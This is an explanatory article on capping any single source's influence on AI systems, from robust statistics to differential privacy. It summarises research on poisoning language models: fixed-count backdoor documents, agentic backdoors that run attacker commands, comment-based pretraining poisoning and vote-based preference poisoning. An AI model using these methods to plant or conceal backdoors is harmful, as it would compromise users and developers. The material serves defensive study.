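# Limiting how much any single source can influence an AI system's decisions

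## What does it mean to cap one source's influence?

An influence cap limits how much any one source can change an AI system's output, whatever information the source provides. AI systems draw on many sources. A language model learns from text by millions of authors, and human raters' judgements then shape how it answers. Once in use, it may read web pages, call software tools and exchange messages with other AI agents. Most of these sources are honest most of the time, but some are mistaken and a few are meant to steer the system, for instance through data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what the trained model does. A cap sets the same limit for every source, so no one needs to know which ones are unreliable.

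A source here is anyone or anything that supplies input, such as a document's author, a rater, an agent, a web page or a tool. Software cannot limit an author directly, so the cap applies to a unit it can count, such as a training example, an account, an agent or a passage of text. The unit is sometimes a poor proxy for the source. If the cap applies to each account, for example, one person with fifty accounts counts as fifty units.

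### Five scores and three ways to combine them

Suppose five people score an answer from an AI system on a scale from 0 to 10. Four honest raters enter 4, 5, 5 and 6. The fifth enters 1,000, and the software has to combine the five numbers into one score.

Taking the mean gives 1,020 divided by 5, or 204, whereas the honest scores alone would have given 5. The fifth rater can produce any result t by entering 5t − 20. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, give the same calculation for any number of voters, so adding voters does not solve the problem. Least-squares regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data, has the same problem. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, reproduce a textbook case in which the good data lie along the line y = 2x and a single stray point swings the fitted line almost to a right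 angle.

With these four honest scores, the median, which is the middle value once the scores are in order, stays at 5 whatever the fifth rater enters.

Clipping means reducing any contribution larger than a fixed size to that size before adding it in. If the software clips every score to the range 0 to 10, the 1,000 becomes a 10 and the mean is 30 divided by 5, or 6. The fifth rater can still pull the mean up to 6 or down to 4, but no further.

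### The origin of the idea in robust statistics

Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone trained a language model. Robust statistics is the study of how to draw sound conclusions from data that may be partly wrong. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, considers Peter Huber's 1964 paper the founding paper of the field. That paper, reprinted as Huber (1992), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, proposed estimators that are "intermediaries between sample mean and sample median".

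To combine the five scores, we can choose the value θ at which their deviations from θ, each passed through a function ψ, add up to zero. This θ is the mean if ψ leaves the deviations unchanged, and the median if ψ keeps only their signs. Huber's ψ leaves small deviations unchanged and clips larger ones to ±k, where k is a constant. With k = 1.5, the scores 4, 5, 5, 6 and 1,000 give θ = 5.375. The deviations of the four honest scores add up to −1.5, and the false score contributes +1.5, however large it is. *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (2023) contrasts bounding each data point's influence in this way with trimming, which discards outliers.

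Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis introduced a tool for measuring such rules, the influence curve, which shows how strongly an estimate reacts when a small amount of bad data lands at a given value. The curve for the mean rises without limit, while the curve for Huber's estimator flattens out. Because influence curves describe only small contamination, Hampel defined the breakdown point to give some indication of how far to trust them, as he recalls in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005). His rule of thumb is that extrapolation from the influence curve works very well up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and is still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

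*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines a rule's finite-sample breakdown point as the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push the result arbitrarily far. For the mean of n numbers, the share is 1/n, since one bad number can move the mean any distance. For the median it is about a half, so with five scores someone would have to replace three.

### The influence bound

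The breakdown point measures what share of the inputs must be false before the result can become absurd. It doesn't measure how far the result can move before then, which matters for AI systems. Davies and Gather point out that anyone who knows the range of possible values in advance can use it to reach a breakdown point of 1. For example, clipping to 0–10 keeps the result on the scale even if all five scores are false, but five liars acting together can still put it anywhere on that scale.

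The influence bound, written L, is the largest change in the output that adding, removing or altering one unit can cause. If n scores are clipped to a range of width R and then averaged, altering one score moves the total by at most R and the mean by at most R/n, so L is R/n. With five scores and a range of 10, L is 2. Allouah and colleagues call the property Lipschitz resilience, after the mathematical term for a function whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

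The median has no finite influence bound. Allouah and colleagues prove this with an evenly split electorate, in which half the voters say 0 and half say some large number D. One more voter can then set the median to either 0 or D, however large D is and however many voters there are. On a scale from 0 to 10, that voter can move the median by at most 10, but this is the whole scale, so the bound gives no protection. Huber's estimator has the same weakness when the data fall into two distant groups. Under both rules, one source has very little influence when honest sources roughly agree but a great deal when they disagree, as they do on the contested questions an attacker would most want to decide.

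| Rule | Result with the false score | Bad scores needed to push the result without limit | Influence bound L for five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 204 | 1 of 5 | None |
| Median | 5 | 3 of 5 | None |
| Mean after clipping to 0–10 | 6 | No number is enough | 2 |

The clipped mean has a weakness too, because L is R/n and so grows as the number of scores shrinks. A lone rater controls the result completely. Allouah and colleagues therefore require one value of L that holds however few people vote, and they design voting rules for sparse scores that meet this requirement.

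### Several sources acting together

Colluders are units that one attacker controls or coordinates, and F is their number. If a rule has influence bound L, then F colluders can move its result by at most F times L, because undoing their changes one at a time takes F steps, and each step alters a single unit and so shifts the result by at most L. Colluders can sometimes reach this limit. For example, if five scores start at 0 and colluders replace them with 10s one at a time, the clipped mean rises from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

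This argument works only if L is the worst case over every data set that could arise. Deleting one unit from the data at hand and measuring what changes does not establish that worst case. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the members of a related group can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. In an extreme case, the median of three honest scores of 5 and five false scores of 100 is 100. Deleting any one false score leaves the median at 100, so each has a measured influence of zero, but deleting all five lowers it to 5.

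The worst case can also overstate how far a particular result could move. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) examines how many observations someone would have to change to move a result by a set amount, and how far changing m observations can move it. For the clipped mean of the four honest scores alone, L is 10/4, or 2.5, so two colluders could in principle shift the mean by 5. Starting from 4, 5, 5 and 6, however, two replacements can shift it by at most 2.75, because the honest scores lie in the middle of the scale and none can be moved across its full width. Figures like this apply only to the data in hand, so they are useful for auditing an existing result, whereas L also holds for data nobody has seen yet.

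### The price in responsiveness

Responsiveness is how quickly and fully a system changes its output when honest sources bring correct new information. Any influence bound restricts it, since the F times L rule applies equally to liars and experts. If L is 0.1, moving a score from 5 to 10 takes at least fifty units, even when the first unit to report the change is right. For the voting rule of Allouah and colleagues, halving L doubles the number of voters their proof requires to guarantee that the rule recovers a view everyone shares. They leave open whether all such rules need this increase in voters or only theirs.

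Robust statisticians have long compared the loss from capping influence to an insurance premium. In *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (2008), Buja and Künsch suggested to Huber that paying up front against things going really badly was a very Swiss idea, and he replied that the idea was Frank Anscombe's. The comparison fits because a premium is due even in years without a fire, just as a clipped mean discards part of an honest extreme score even when no attacker is present.

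### Proofs, probabilities and track records

The evidence that a system withstands bad sources varies widely in strength. The strongest is a worst-case proof, such as the one behind the bound of 2 on the clipped mean of five scores. That bound holds against any attacker because the proof covers every score that anyone could enter. A worst-case proof about one particular output is called a certificate. It shows that the output stays the same, or good enough, under every attack within a stated budget. The median of the five scores has a certificate for a budget of one because it is 5 whatever the fifth rater does, even though the median in general has no finite L.

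A certificate may be available for only some outputs. In its report on attacks against machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of randomized smoothing, which returns the answer a classifier is most likely to give when random noise is added to the input. The method typically yields certificates for only a subset of test cases.

A probabilistic bound is a weaker guarantee. Differential privacy, for instance, limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome of a computation. If the limit is a factor of 1.1, an outcome that had a probability of 1% without the record has a probability of at most 1.1% with it. A bad outcome can still happen, but one record cannot make it much more likely. If a rule has a finite L, adding random noise in proportion to L is enough to provide this guarantee.

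The most common kind of evidence that a cap works, and the weakest, is that it has stopped the attacks people have tried so far. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each one. Those defences dealt with inputs altered at the time of use, and most were not influence caps. Caps have the same weakness, though, because an attacker who can study a cap will choose the attack after the defender has chosen the cap.

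### Limiting, detecting and discouraging

Detection is a different strategy from capping. NIST describes methods that clean the training data before training starts, including one that tests each example and excludes it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. A source caught by such a filter loses all its influence, whereas a capped source keeps some. But a filter doesn't protect against a lie it misses. If the fifth rater had entered 7 instead of 1,000, no outlier test would have flagged the rating, and the mean would have moved from 5 to 5.4. A cap covers that case too, because it limits a source's influence without having to identify the source as bad. In practice the two strategies work well together.

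A cap also doesn't remove a source's reason to lie. Suppose the fifth rater thinks the answer deserves an 8. Reporting 8 gives a clipped mean of 5.6, while reporting 10 gives 6, which is closer to 8, so the rater gains by exaggerating even with the cap in place. Under the median, exaggerating gains the rater nothing here, because the result is 5 either way. Voting theorists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Allouah and colleagues prove an influence bound for their voting rule but leave open whether it is strategyproof.

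### Units and the actors behind them

Any influence cap therefore raises three questions. What does it guarantee, and what kind of evidence supports that guarantee? How much less responsive does it make the system? What happens when sources coordinate? Coordination is the hardest to deal with because the guarantee applies to individual units, and one actor may control many of them.

Researchers in differential privacy know this gap well because they have to state what counts as one record. NIST's glossary entry *event-level privacy* describes a guarantee whose unit is a single event, such as one transaction or one row of a table, so someone with 300 transactions counts as 300 units. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* warns that units in real deployments may not correspond to individuals, which obscures what the guarantee means. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* discusses a data release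 whose designers chose a level of protection for 99% of users and derived the limit per action from it. The 1% who contributed the most actions had weaker protection. That exception may be tolerable for privacy, but it is more worrying for influence, because the people with the weakest protection are also those whose data can change the result most, and an attacker can join them by being very active.

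In every setting, an actor that holds k units can have up to k times L influence. Capping each unit's influence therefore caps an actor's influence only if something else limits how many units the actor can obtain, and on the open internet such limits are often easy to get around. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate participants; Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. Units can also share an error without any attacker. If a hundred websites copy one news agency's mistake, a system that counts pages treats them as a hundred units, and the mistake can move its answer by up to a hundred times L.

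## Does the sheer number of sources already dilute each one?

People often argue that large systems don't need influence caps because one contributor among millions cannot matter. This is true of a clipped mean, where a million scores from 0 to 10 give an influence bound L of only a hundred-thousandth of a point. A language model learns from a vast number of web pages, so it seems that any one page should have almost no effect either.

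Adding more sources does not always dilute each one, because a trained model is not an average of its documents. Experiments published since 2025 show that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a specific behaviour in a model almost regardless of how much other text it learns from, at least when the behaviour is simple.

### How many documents it takes

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers adjust it on smaller, more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data. Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount for a large model.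 *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models' datasets contained far more clean text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each dataset and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

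The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish when its input contained a particular trigger and behave normally otherwise. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the resulting text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

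The pattern also held for a different behaviour. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the number of successive steps containing some poison matters too.

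They found much the same in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes to make the model switch language more than 80% of the time. On the curve they fitted to these results, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five.

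These figures imply a minimum value for the influence bound L. Let the output be the probability that the model switches language after the trigger, which starts near zero. If dilution worked as it does in a mean, L would be 1/n, and 90 altered examples could raise that probability by at most 9 percentage points when n is 1,000 and 0.09 points when n is 100,000. It actually rose by about 80 points in both cases, so by the F times L rule, L must be at least 0.8/90, or about 0.009, at every size tested.

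### A fixed count compared with a fixed share

An attack would become harder as datasets grew if it needed a fixed share of the data, but it becomes easier if it needs a fixed number of documents, because the attacker has more places to plant them. The table compares Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models at the standard ratio. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

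| | 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed if an attack takes 0.1% of all tokens | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough in the experiments | 250 | 250 |
| Share of all tokens in those 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents one source could supply under a cap of 0.001% of tokens | about 71 | about 1,550 |

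The last row shows why a cap against this kind of attack has to limit the number of documents from each source rather than their share of the dataset. On the smaller dataset, a limit of 0.001% per source keeps each source below 100 documents, which was too few for the attack to work, but on the larger dataset the same limit allows six times as many documents as the attack needs.

A cap on each source's influence also has to count one actor's documents together, which is difficult on the open web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites would end up in a training set. They simulated the process on real crawled pages, without posting anything. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the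 resulting documents passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give an attacker about a 0.13% chance of success on a random page. Getting 250 documents into the training set would therefore take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The documents would come from many unrelated websites, so a cap per page or per site would count them as many small sources. The estimate depends on one openly published filtering pipeline, and a company's private one may remove more or less.

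### Why clean text doesn't drown out a trigger

A source is diluted only by other documents that bear on the same question. Billions of pages show a model how to continue an ordinary English sentence, so an attacker's few hundred can't change how it does that. But if the attacker invents a trigger that appears nowhere else, the attacker's documents alone determine what the model learns to produce after it.

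*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) shows the same effect in a simple mathematical model, but for a different kind of harm. It examines how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary clean text when a share ε of its training data is corrupted. In the paper's own training runs, the damage grew roughly in proportion to ε^a, where a was not a whole number. This was unexpected, because the paper proves that if learning responds smoothly to the poison and the clean model is already at its optimum, the damage should generally grow with ε², so that halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter.

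To explain the difference, the paper analyses a regression problem with many separate quantities to estimate, where each training example carries information about only one of them. A few honest examples are very large, and the learner clips every contribution at a level τ. Raising τ preserves more of the large honest examples' contributions, but it also lets each poisoned example contribute more.

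The result depends on how much honest data there is for each quantity:

- When data are ample, every quantity has many honest examples and a few poisoned ones. The poison shifts each estimate by about ετ, so the squared error it causes is about (ετ)².
- When data are sparse, each quantity has only a handful of honest examples. Poison reaches only a small fraction of the quantities, in proportion to ε, but wherever it lands a single poisoned example can shift the estimate by about τ. The squared error, averaged over all the quantities, is about ετ².

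Since ε is small, ετ² is much larger than ε²τ². Halder and colleagues then choose the best τ for each case. If the chance that an honest example exceeds size t falls as t^(−q), the damage grows as ε^(2−2/q) with ample data and as ε^(q/(q+2)) with sparse data. For q = 2 these are ε and the square root of ε. Removing 99% of the poison would then cut the damage to a hundredth in the first case but only to a tenth in the second. (For extremely heavy tails, with q below about 1.24, the order reverses.)

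Both pieces of work suggest that a few bad examples dominate wherever honest ones are rare. A made-up trigger is the extreme case because no honest examples contain it. The two differ on what happens as the dataset grows. Suppose the attacker's 250 documents stay fixed while the dataset grows from 12 to 260 billion tokens, so that ε falls by a factor of about 22. In the regression model with q = 2, the overall damage falls by the same factor with ample data and by a factor of about 4.7 with sparse data. Dilution therefore protects average quality, though slowly. The backdoors of Souly and colleagues did not weaken in this way.

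These results are compatible because a backdoor barely affects average quality. Souly and colleagues found almost no change in a poisoned Pythia model's scores on standard tests. A developer who looked only at such scores would miss the attack. The theory doesn't predict the figure of 250 because it doesn't model backdoors. Halder and colleagues also say that its connection to language models still depends on unproven assumptions.

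Adding clean data can even help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned fine-tuning examples may fail to produce a backdoor on its own but produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that, with the poisoned examples alone, the model could link the bad behaviour to any feature they share. The clean examples share most of those features but not the bad behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the feature that predicts it. Testing the poisoned examples alone would therefore underestimate the danger.

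### Harder behaviours and later training

The figure of 250 has important limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

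The tests they did run suggest that later training helps. When they continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, though they saw no clear pattern. Fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English brought the success rate close to zero, and around 100 such examples brought it below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo. This test favours the defender, however, because the new examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so precisely.

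In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, tested a harder behaviour. They tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. The attack never worked with 250 poisoned documents at any model size tested, and with 2,500 it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even though the researchers gave each model 32 attempts per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt worked.

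The attack survived with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, which was roughly half a million documents. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the target's machine, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. All three models had learned from the same amount of text, so greater size made them more vulnerable. With a rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

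So the number of documents an attack needs varies, and it seems to rise steeply with the complexity of the behaviour and the amount of clean training that follows. Hu and colleagues' results don't settle whether the number is constant for a given complex behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 20.8% of prompts for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more text. Dilution could explain the difference, but these were single runs, and repeated runs at the higher dose varied widely.

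Backdoors are also a special case because they need a trigger to take effect. Graf and colleagues instead tried to shift a model's general preferences in ordinary use, for example towards one of two car makers. Without poison, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice in 52.5% of comparisons. That rose to 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned and to 71.5% at 0.1%.

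Here too the amount of poison seems to matter more than its share. At 0.001%, preferences shifted by 3.0 points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 11.2 points in the largest model, which was trained on 20 times as much text and so 20 times as much poison. When the small model received about 260,000 tokens of poison, roughly half the large model's 520,000, its preferences shifted by 9.5 points. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive. Clean instruction training then removed most of the effect in the larger models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was only 2 to 3 points above its unpoisoned counterpart afterward, at all three doses.

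### One user with a vote

Post-training is sometimes open to outsiders. Many companies let users vote answers up or down and later use the votes for preference learning, which trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Each user seems to have very little power, because the model writes the answers and one user's votes are a tiny part of the total. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with no other access could change what a model states as fact.

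The attacker asks questions in a way that sometimes makes the model give a false answer, then votes for the false answers and against the true ones. The researchers simulated the resulting records and used them to train two open models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B. Their main results are for Zephyr. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% came from the attacker and the rest from ordinary feedback data.

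An attacker with direct control over the poisoned examples could make the model choose a false claim about an invented creature in 97% of two-option questions and repeat it in 93% of open-ended answers. With only prompts and votes, the attacker raised the rate on two-option questions from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the type of prompt. Blind guessing would give 50%, so at the lower end the model no longer favored the right answer but had not reliably adopted the false one. Its general ability hardly changed. On a short test covering many academic subjects, it scored 63.2% before the direct attack, 62.9% after it, and about 60% after the vote-based attacks.

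Dilution gave little protection here either. An attack using false financial news raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 80.7%. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the rate was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other matters and so don't counteract them.

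The effect is much weaker when the model has to answer in its own words. False news and facts about invented creatures mostly failed to appear in open-ended answers, even with training sets of up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already produce than to overwrite what it has learned. The effect was also smaller under direct preference optimisation, another common training method, at 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers.

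It is unclear how far this carries over to a commercial chatbot. The models were small, and companies may filter feedback in ways that Hillel and colleagues could not examine. A 10% share is also far more than one user could normally supply. If a company trained on a million votes, 10% would be 100,000 votes, and the 200 votes in the main experiment would be only 0.02%. The test with 10,000 clean examples went down to a share of about 1%, and it is unknown whether 100 votes would still work among millions. If the count matters more than the share, a company would do better to limit votes per account than to rely on having many users. A limit of ten votes would keep one account well below 100, but a person with ten accounts could still reach it.

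## What does clipping each training example guarantee?

Besides limiting how many documents or votes each source may supply to the training data, a developer can limit how far each example moves the model during training. The standard method, differentially private training, clips every example's contribution and then adds random noise. Its proven guarantee protects well against one bad example but weakens exponentially as an attacker adds more.

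### Clipping and noise, step by step

An example's gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, how much a slight increase in that parameter would change the model's error on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction to reduce the error. An example whose gradient is far larger than the others can dominate that average.

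Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, prevents this. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out each step as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of B examples and compute each one's gradient separately.
2. Measure the length, or norm, of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). If it exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink the whole gradient until its length is C.
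3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to every number in the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by B, multiply by a small constant called the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

For example, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it to C = 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). If the batch holds 100 examples and the learning rate is 0.1, no example can move the parameters by more than 0.1 × 1/100, or 0.001, in that step.

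But clipping alone doesn't limit how much one example can change the final model. An example usually appears in many steps, so its pushes add up. More importantly, each step starts from the parameters the previous one left, so a small push from one example changes the gradients of all the honest examples that follow. In a clipped mean, by contrast, the honest scores stay the same whatever the liar enters. If the honest examples push a parameter away from zero by 10% of its current value at every step, two training runs that start with that parameter 0.001 apart will be more than 1 apart after 73 steps, even if the bad example never appears again.

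Adding noise at each step addresses this. Removing one example changes the clipped sum by at most C, and the noise varies by a comparable amount, so the same result could plausibly have come from data without that example. Later steps start from the noisy result and can't undo the effect of the noise. Each further use of the example weakens the guarantee by a known amount, and the developer can add up these amounts over the whole run. The result is differential privacy, which limits how much one example can change the probability of any outcome, though two runs may still end with very different models.

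### From privacy to a limit on poisoning

The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Let S be any set of possible trained models, such as all those with a working backdoor. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ.

A smaller ε means a stricter limit. At ε = 2, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e², or about 7.4. The δ is a small extra allowance, and when it is zero, researchers call the guarantee pure differential privacy.

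Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this definition into a bound on attacks. They describe the attacker's aim as a cost that is never negative and that falls to zero when the attacker gets exactly the desired model. If J(D) is the expected cost on clean data and J(D̃) is the expected cost after the attacker alters k records, pure differential privacy guarantees that

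J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(D).

The proof changes the records one at a time. Each change can divide the expected cost by at most e^ε, so k changes can divide it by at most e^(kε). This resembles the F times L rule, except that the effects multiply. The same argument limits the attacker's chance of success, because an outcome with probability p on clean data has probability at most e^(kε) × p after the attack.

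The table applies both bounds at ε = 2 to a cost that starts at 100 and to an outcome that starts with a one-in-a-million chance.

| Records altered (k) | Largest possible factor, e^(2k) | Lowest possible expected cost | Highest possible chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 13.5 | 0.0007% |
| 5 | about 22,000 | 0.0045 | 2.2% |
| 250 | about 10^217 | practically 0 | 100% |

The limit on the outcome's probability reaches 100% at seven altered records, far fewer than the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To keep the outcome's probability below 1% with 250 altered records, a developer would need an ε of about 0.037.

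The bound is weaker still for DP-SGD, because its bell-curve noise gives a δ above zero. The limit on success becomes e^(kε) × (p + a) − a, where a = δ/(e^ε − 1). An outcome that is impossible on clean data stays impossible under pure differential privacy, but when δ is positive, a finite number of records can remove the limit.

These are worst cases, and real attacks do less damage. Ma and colleagues attacked small private models by searching for the most damaging changes to k records. On a synthetic dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, altering 10 points had little effect, but the attacks grew stronger as k rose from 20 to 100. On medical records from 310 patients, also with ε = 0.1, they pushed a model towards classifying ten patients with abnormal spines as normal.

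The attacks still fell short of the theoretical limit. Ma and colleagues suggest that the limit may be too pessimistic because it does not account for how a specific learning method works, or that their attacks may have been too weak. Private training may therefore protect better than it is proven to, but the only evidence for this is that known attacks have not reached the limit.

### VaultGemma

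In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from the start with DP-SGD. At the time, it was the largest model trained this way whose parameters anyone could download. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

One record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can contain several short documents joined together or part of a long one. The training mixture can include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. If a short document appears seven times, the general rule for groups of records multiplies its ε by seven, giving 14. The document could then multiply an outcome's probability by up to 1.2 million.

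With VaultGemma's figures, the formula above shows that the proof offers little protection against an organised attack. If clean data would never produce a given outcome, the limit on its probability still rises to 46% after an attacker adds 12 sequences, and at 13 the formula sets no limit. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would fill about 410 sequences. These figures are conservative, because calculations designed specifically for DP-SGD give somewhat tighter limits for groups of records.

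The guarantee is more useful for its original purpose of stopping a model from revealing individual training texts. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested produced some.

VaultGemma scores much lower than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and closer to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

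| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe this as a gap of roughly five years. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

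Private training also needs a lot of computing power. Each update to VaultGemma combined gradients from about 518,000 sequences, and Google ran 100,000 updates on 2,048 of its specialised chips. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, equivalent to four passes through its 13-trillion-token dataset.

The batches have to be this large because the noise affects every parameter. VaultGemma's σ was about 0.61, so across a billion parameters the noise in each update had a total length of about 19,000C. The clipped gradients of 1,000 sequences can add up to at most 1,000C, which is much smaller than the noise, but those of 518,000 sequences can add up to as much as 518,000C. Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches practical, which limits how much text the model can take in at once.

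### Rare facts and minority patterns

The largest gap in the table is on general knowledge, where an answer may depend on a fact that few documents mention. Capping each example's influence makes both these facts and planted falsehoods harder for the model to learn.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured this effect by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, and varying how often each one appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, or 900 times altogether, for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

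A version of GPT-2 that started from random parameters, as in pretraining, did worse. At ε = 1,311, which gives practically no privacy, a fact had to appear 30 times per pass for the model to learn it. At every stricter setting, the model learned nothing. These thresholds are rough because the test used only five facts at each frequency.

Models that have not learned a fact tend to state something false instead. Ramesh and colleagues asked several models to write Wikipedia-style articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but is twice its size. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles. Ramesh and colleagues also found that privately fine-tuned models spread their predictions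 over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

The same weakness probably hinders attackers. A backdoor is also an association the model must learn from only a few documents, so a model that can't learn a fact from 900 repetitions may not learn a trigger from 250 documents. However, Ramesh and colleagues didn't test poisoning, and an attacker can design documents that are easier to learn from than repetitions of a plain fact.

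Clipping can also make a model learn less from minority groups. Examples of an unusual dialect or a rare disease often have large gradients because the model predicts them badly. Suppose a batch has 990 common examples with gradients of length 1 and 10 rare ones with gradients of length 10. Before clipping, the rare examples supply 100 of the total length of 1,090, or about 9%. After clipping at C = 1, they supply 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Noise then obscures small contributions further. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) lists discriminatory effects among the risks of private training in its review of earlier work.

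### One author with many records

The guarantee for each record does little to limit the influence of an author who supplies thousands. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on 240,173 records from the emails of Enron, a US energy company. The median sender had 2 records and the busiest had 5,049. If each record has an ε of 1, the general rule for groups gives the busiest sender an ε of 5,049, which is too large to be a useful limit.

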